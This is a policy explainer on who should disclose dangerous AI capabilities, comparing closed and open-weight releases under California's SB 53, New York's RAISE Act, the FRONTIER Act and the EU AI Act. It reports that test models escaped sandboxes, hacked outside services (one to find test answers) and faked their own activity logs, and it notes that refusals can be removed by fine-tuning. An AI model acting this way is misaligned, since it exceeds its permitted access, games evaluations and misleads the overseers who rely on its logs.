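# Who should disclose dangerous AI capabilities: frontier developers and open-weight model releases

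## Open-weight models, dangerous capabilities and kinds of disclosure

Some AI models can help a person carry out a biological or cyber attack. Companies test for such abilities before they release a model, and governments are deciding which companies must test, what they must report and to whom. So far, most of the duties fall on a few frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. But many capable models are released as files that anyone can download, and rules written for companies that run their models as a service may not suit these. Much of the dispute over how to divide the duties concerns what a developer can still do after releasing a model.

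### From hosted service to open source

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights can be copied like any other file.

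The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, arranges the options for releasing a model by how much access they give. At one end is a model that nobody outside the company can use. Next are models that people use through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model over the API, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. All of these models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them, if at all, only through a service that the developer controls. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. More open releases also include the training data and code, and the most open have no restrictions on use.

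Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", which is looser than the term's usual meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, counts training data as a key element of a fully open-source model, PBS reports, and most open-weight developers do not publish theirs. The distinction matters more for scrutiny than for misuse. The weights alone are enough to run and change a model, and outsiders can use them to test what it does, but they cannot see what data it was trained on.

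Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient data on site. A small team can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers can also check a developer's claims by testing the model directly, which a closed service only partly allows.

### What a developer loses when the weights are public

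Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers build some into the model, mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests. They place others around the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. The safeguards around the model work because the weights stay on the developer's servers, which handle every request.

Several recent works list what is lost when that arrangement ends, and the lists largely agree. The following table combines the lists from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

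| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use and investigate abuse | The developer can see requests and answers | The developer sees nothing of copies that run elsewhere |
| Filter requests and answers | Filters run on the developer's servers | Whoever runs the model can switch a filter off |
| Screen, limit or ban users | Accounts, identity checks and rate limits | Anyone with a copy can use it without an account |
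| Patch a flaw | One update reaches every user | The developer can offer a new version, and users may keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The developer ends the service | The developer can stop its own downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Rely on trained refusals | They hold unless a user finds a way round them | Anyone with the weights and some skill can train them away |

Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and users came to download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI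 could have published a correction and hoped that people would install it.

Open-weight models are released with their trained refusals, but users can easily remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods for making refusals tamper-resistant within minutes. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data appears to be more robust. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found it over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, a user can still supply the missing information while using the model, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective.

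Hosting sites and developers keep some influence after release. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, though a determined one will find another copy. Developers can embed fingerprints that help trace altered versions, but these are hard to make durable. Developers can also delay releasing the weights, the step they can't reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave wider access through an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until then, the company had every control in the middle column of the table.

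Open-weight developers accept most of this account. DeepSeek, one of the best known, published a summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company acknowledges that the guardrails on its own servers do not come with the weights. It therefore assesses its hosted service and the publication of weights separately, and it runs its tests without those guardrails for every model it plans to open.

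The contrast between closed and open models can be overstated. Users bypass the safeguards of closed models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering, and Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning over a company's own API can also override them. Thieves might also steal the weights. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, which for a time limits the worst uses mainly to well-resourced groups. That protection is weak, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model for everyone else. The more lasting difference is that a developer that hosts its model can respond when it learns of a failure, provided it is watching and willing to act, while a developer that has published the weights has few ways to learn of a failure and fewer to respond.

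### Dangerous capabilities, uplift and marginal risk

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could help cause mass harm. For example, a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology might try to produce a known pathogen and keep failing in the laboratory. A model that could diagnose the problem and coach that person to success would have a dangerous biological capability. A model would have a dangerous cyber capability if someone with little training could point it at a hospital's computer network and have it find an unreported flaw and write a program to exploit it. The hospital's staff could use the same ability to find and repair the flaw first, which is why many authors prefer the term "dual-use capability".

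Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. Researchers can measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the usual tools, then comparing how far each gets on a safe stand-in for the task. The result depends heavily on which tools count as usual and whose performance is measured. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they differed on both points as of December 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools that existed in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline was a world without generative AI. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, a test that seems to excuse a model whose help an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic set one threshold at significant help to people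 with basic technical training, and a higher one at substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same experiment and disagree about whether they had anything to report.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model can help a novice much more than a 2021 search engine could and still pose little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

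Marginal risk is useful for judging a single open release but harder to apply to a series, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive models can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Developers and lawmakers use "disclosure" for at least four different acts, and a company can perform one of them thoroughly while neglecting the rest.

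A developer that publishes a safety policy discloses how it intends to act, but not what its current models can do. Typically, the developer says it will add certain safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. A company has this information before any particular model exists and can publish it at any time.

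Developers usually publish test results in a model report, also known as a model card or system card, which sets out a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The developer has the results during training and in the weeks before release, but the public normally gets them on release day, if at all. Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyber-offensive abilities, according to an unnamed source, and had not made the results public. When the results for a closed model are not published, outsiders can do little more than probe the service. Open weights let outsiders test the model directly, but only after it has become available to attackers as well.

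The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes incident reporting as a one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority and within a defined period after the event. A company can report only the incidents it knows about. A developer that hosts its model often will know, because it has usage records. When someone does harm with a downloaded copy, the first to know may be the victim, the police or a security firm, and the developer may never hear of it. The same reporting duty can therefore produce very different amounts of information from open and closed developers.

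Ideally, a government or affected parties are warned about a newly found capability before it causes harm, and often before the public knows. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a procedure for the United States based on software security, where people who find a flaw commonly tell those who can fix it before telling the public. The finder, who may be the developer or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a government coordinator, who passes serious reports to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for the threatened systems. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the news becomes public, which a model report published on the same day as the model cannot do. In one of the proposal's worked examples, a developer discovers an offensive cyber ability in an unreleased model, and the government and AI companies then use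 that ability to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Developers already give such warnings informally. A developer may brief an agency on a novel capability or on early findings from its own testing, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes, on terms the two agree. The forum's member firms also signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about "capabilities of concern", including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the forum's *Progress Update* says that they have done so. That agreement covers only members, so a hospital, a water utility or a developer outside the forum is not entitled to any of this information.

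### Who knows first and who spreads the capability

The developers with the strongest models usually learn of a new capability first, because they are testing systems that no one else has. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of its cyber abilities. Zhang cites this decision as an example of a safety policy at work. At that point one company had most of the knowledge about those abilities, and very few people had access to them. Access may become widest later, when a different developer publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities. Recent estimates put this lag at months rather than years.

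This splits disclosure into two tasks. If the first company to develop a dangerous capability has to report it, defenders can get time to prepare, but that duty does not cover the later open-weight release that makes the capability widely available. The company behind that release could also be required to report, but by then it is already known that AI models can have the capability, and the company may be smaller, in another country, or unaware of what its model can do. The earlier report can't replace the later one, because a result for one model does not establish that another has the same capability. Somebody has to repeat the tests on the later model, and it is not obvious who should pay for them or see the results.

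Bengio and colleagues describe the policy question as whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements or, conversely, enjoy special exemptions. These are two of the four main positions. The first places the duties on the largest developers, whether or not they release their weights, because they reach new capabilities first and can best afford the testing. The second holds that the same duties should apply to open and closed models of equal capability. Anthropic took a similar position in July 2026, when it called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The third holds that the law should exempt or protect open-weight models, because their benefits to research, competition and public scrutiny are large and reporting duties could discourage people from releasing them. The fourth would require developers to give stronger proof of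 safety before they publish weights than before they open a hosted service, because they cannot take back published weights.

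## The view that the duties should fall on the largest developers

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed for the developers of the most powerful models. A bill in Congress would set similar duties nationwide. Under the California law and the federal bill, a company's duties depend on how much computation it used to train its model and how much money it earns or spends, and depend little on whether it publishes the weights.

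### Why start with a few companies

Much of the case is that a government that wants early warning of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model has to get it from the developer. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, had crossed the company's own critical threshold for cyberattacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

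Testing and containing these models is also expensive. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and evaluation had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for this, while a five-person start-up probably can't. OpenAI made the same point in a 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

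A small group of companies is also easier to supervise. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could read every report from six companies, send auditors to their offices and notice if one stopped reporting. It could not do the same for the thousands of people who post modified models online.

The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act argue along these lines. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues in July 2026. In their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says it focuses "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares smaller firms "unnecessary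 federal red tape".

This approach divides developers of open-weight models by size. Meta would owe the same reports for a very large open model as for a closed one. A hospital's software team that adapts a small open model to summarise patient notes would owe nothing, which supporters think is right because the team is very unlikely to create a new means of mass harm.

### Where the computation threshold came from

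Most American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the individual additions and multiplications performed in training. The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model above that threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025 and, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), did not provide a meaningful replacement.

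The order's number remained in use after the order ended. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the computation thresholds in later US bills back to it. The number is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, so it can tell in advance whether the rules will apply.

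### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's text is available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

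Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report need only give a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A reader could not learn from this whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

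SB 53 places most of its duties to disclose danger on large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it uses, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to an early-warning system, because they cover models that the public can't yet use.

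The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
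- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model poses no marginal risk because a rival's free model gives the same answers. The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks a network on its own, but does not clearly cover one that coaches a human hacker through each step.

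A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

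Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the computation threshold has reporting duties but faces no fine for ignoring them.

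SB 53 has no separate rule for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes offering the weights for download. A large developer must provide its risk summaries by the day it publishes the weights, as it would when launching a hosted service. It does not have to warn anyone earlier or meet a higher safety standard.

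### What happened in the first year

The best-known incident of the law's first year fell outside its reporting rule, according to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software from outside, used it to reach a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

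At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED attributes this to the requirement for injury or catastrophic harm, and to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion is narrower than that account suggests, because it applies only to deceptive behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. After the hearing, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which arguably brings the case closer to the law's clause on deception. The Attorney General has since opened an investigation.

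Legislators also don't know how well companies are following the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Annual audits might have settled such questions. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill required them, with a delay to let the auditing industry grow, but the enacted law does not. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws make developers report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

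In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. The guide treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The guide finds that risks once considered hypothetical became documented concerns during the year, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step", but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effect. Taken with the August hearing, this suggests that companies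 have begun to disclose, but the state has not yet built much of the system for checking their disclosures.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that this could create a "moat" around OpenAI if the state eventually extended the rules to more companies, though he also thought the protections might be needed. His worry is an argument for a high size threshold, which would spare smaller rivals the compliance costs.

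### New York's law and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It adopts California's definition of a covered model and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

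Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. One important difference is the regulator. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the amendment creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and adds registration requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad authority to make and enforce rules, while California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews reports. New York may therefore be able to fix some gaps through regulation where California would need new legislation.

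Open weights make it common for unaffiliated third parties to modify a model. Governor Hochul wrote in a memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that in such cases the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. That is fair to the developer, but the report may contain very little.

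The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than SB 53 in most respects.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Higher tiers | Large: over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
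| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable in every case |
| Maximum penalty for disclosure failures | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, for any frontier developer |
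| Changes to the thresholds | A state department recommends changes each year | An official can raise them but not lower them |

The bill's broader definition would probably have required the Hugging Face incident to be reported within 72 hours. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop, so it covers human hackers who get guidance from AI more clearly than SB 53 does.

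The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the company's answer. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend or restrict the model.

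The bill comes closer than SB 53 to treating open weights separately. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had run a model as a service for six months would then have to produce a new report by the time it published the weights. The Secretary's emergency orders would cover altered versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to strangers who already have a copy.

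The bill would also override much of state law. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban on state rules would protect the developer of any AI model, while the federal duties that would replace those rules start at 10²⁶ operations. A state worried about a small open-weight model could not make its developer publish test results for catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require it.

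Obernolte's bill went to a House committee in July 2026. After the August hearing, Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with these questions.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

Apart from a federal review of some models before release, the main national arrangement for the largest developers is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight, while *Trump's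 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as including an instruction to "police yourselves". The terms have since become more specific. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

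Several signatories publish weights, including Meta with Llama, OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google with Gemma and Nvidia with Nemotron. Auditors could therefore examine how these companies decide whether a model is safe to release openly. DeepSeek, Z.AI and the other Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models are not signatories.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. His proposed law for frontier companies would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that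 established companies shape to their own advantage. As with OpenAI's request to California, the charge is weaker if small rivals are exempt. But rules limited to the frontier would miss an open-weight model that reaches the same capabilities a year later. Anthropic's July proposal would cover such a model.

### Whether size is a good measure of danger

Opponents of size thresholds object that they track money and computation, when what matters is what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3, the open-weight model from which the company built R1, shows how far apart these can be. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 37 billion of its weights active for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token:

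6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computation set as the SB 53 threshold. When the model came out in December 2024, it performed close to the leading closed models in DeepSeek's own tests. V3 was not known to be dangerous, and the best open-weight models of 2026 may have used much more computation. Still, a developer could evidently get close to the frontier of the time while staying far below the threshold.

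Progress in training methods makes the problem worse. Suppose the first model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. The first developer has to report because its model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Two years later the same ability takes exactly 10²⁶, which is not over the threshold, so the next developer to reach it has no duties under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. If that developer publishes the weights, the ability spreads furthest through a model that its developer did not have to report on.

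Revenue is an even worse measure, particularly for companies that give their models away. Under SB 53, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and $400 million in revenue could publish the weights of a model above the computation threshold without disclosing any results on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, but a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to be considered large. A company that had spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

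California's politicians have acknowledged that a focus on the largest models has limits. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, in 2024, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has much the same focus. In its opening findings, the Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that countless models are already free to download and that nobody fully understands their risks.

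One reply is that governments can update the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, after considering views from the open-source community and others. But only the Legislature can make the change, and the department's task is to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the frontier advances, this focus will tend to push the threshold up. The FRONTIER Act ties its thresholds to catastrophic risk, which is a better aim, but it allows officials only to raise them. If a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

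Another reply is to add a capability threshold, which would apply to any model that can do a specified harmful thing, whatever it cost to train. This tracks the danger more closely but is harder to administer. A developer can estimate computation in advance but must test a model to learn what it can do, so even developers who turn out to have no duties would have to pay for some tests. Companies also measure uplift against different baselines, as METR found, so the law would have to specify the tests and keep them current. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests do poorly on the first two criteria but well on the third for open-weight models, because outsiders can repeat the tests.

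A law could impose the full duties on the largest developers automatically and let a regulator add a smaller one after finding a dangerous capability in its model. CSIS notes that the European Union has a version of this, with a lower computation threshold and a power to designate smaller models. For an open-weight model, a government laboratory could run the tests without the developer's help or money. But attackers would also have the weights by then, so the designation would mainly secure better information about the developer's next model. To catch the first model before release, the law would need a cheap screening test for models trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, which would bring in many of the small developers this approach is meant to spare.

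## The view that open and closed models should carry the same duties

Size thresholds can miss a cheap but dangerous model. Supporters of equal treatment would base the duties on what a model can do, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) makes this case against the apparent exemption of open-weight models from the Trump administration's review of advanced models before release. The review is nominally voluntary and largely secret. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a "terrible idea", but sees no reason to excuse their developers from reducing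 risk.

### The argument and its premises

MacCarthy's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary use of a highly capable model creates significant and foreseeable risks, whether the model is open or closed.
2. A company that develops such a model should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.
3. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision.
4. A company therefore can't escape the duty by choosing to publish.

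He would include open-weight models in the current review and in any mandatory system that Congress later creates.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that publication is a separate decision. That claim is convincing for accidents. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) tends to break out of its intended environment, it will have that tendency on anyone's computer. MacCarthy concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

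The claim is weaker for deliberate misuse, where the risk depends partly on the safeguards between the user and the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up several of those safeguards.

Research on biology suggests that openness is a poor guide to danger. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey that identified 1,107 AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, and 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A rule that exempted open tools would therefore have missed most of the potentially dangerous ones, and one that covered only open tools would have missed the rest. Chan and colleagues want responsibilities to depend on capability thresholds.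 However, many of the surveyed tools are specialised, and current frontier laws cover only general-purpose models.

### Meta's Muse Spark, closed and then open

MacCarthy's main example is Muse Spark, a family of models that Meta opened up in stages. The first version appeared in April 2026 inside the company's own assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risks acceptable for that use. In July, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API.

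Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that without safeguards, the model could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological catastrophe, which put it at Meta's "high risk" threshold. Meta could not rule out the same for cyberattacks. The model scored 52% on a virology troubleshooting test, while virologists scored 22% in their own specialities, according to Chan and colleagues. It solved 93% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, up from 65% for the previous version. On ExploitGym, a much harder set, it solved less than 1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 15%.

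Meta released the model because it concluded that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Those safeguards, which Meta described as tailored to the API, included trained refusals, ways of deterring persistent abusers and analysis of users' activity over long periods. Only the refusals would remain on a downloaded copy, and a user could remove them with further training.

Muse Spark 1.1 had also caused an incident during testing. Irregular, an outside firm measuring the model's hacking ability, misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. The model then got into another company's internal systems and altered them. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its testing partner. In a statement quoted in *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Reuters, 2026), Meta compared the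 case to earlier ones at other companies. Meta disclosed the incident on August 5, almost four weeks after opening the API.

By the time MacCarthy wrote, Meta had promised to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. He argued that it made no sense to let Meta test version 1.2 less rigorously than 1.1 just because it planned to publish the weights.

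On October 15, Meta released version 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that it had tested for the most severe risks and found that the model met its thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". For the closed version 1.1, it had a report of more than 100 pages ready on the day the API opened. The fuller evidence therefore came later for the open model, even though Meta could not withdraw it after release as it could the closed one.

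Version 1.1 needed safeguards to get below the high-risk threshold, and some of them involved monitoring users. Meta can't monitor people who run version 1.2 on their own machines, so it must have relied on the refusals, on a lower estimate of the model's capabilities or on a different standard. Meta did not specify which in its announcement.

Meta's own decisions also suggest that how a model is released affects its risk. The company assessed the first version for use inside its assistant, then reassessed the family when it opened an API, because outside developers could do more with the model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company has kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed for reasons of security as well as performance. MacCarthy is right that an intention to publish should not excuse a company from testing, but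 the results can mean different things for different kinds of release.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that comes close to MacCarthy's position. It reduces paperwork for ordinary open models, but not for the most capable ones.

The text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties. The developer must:

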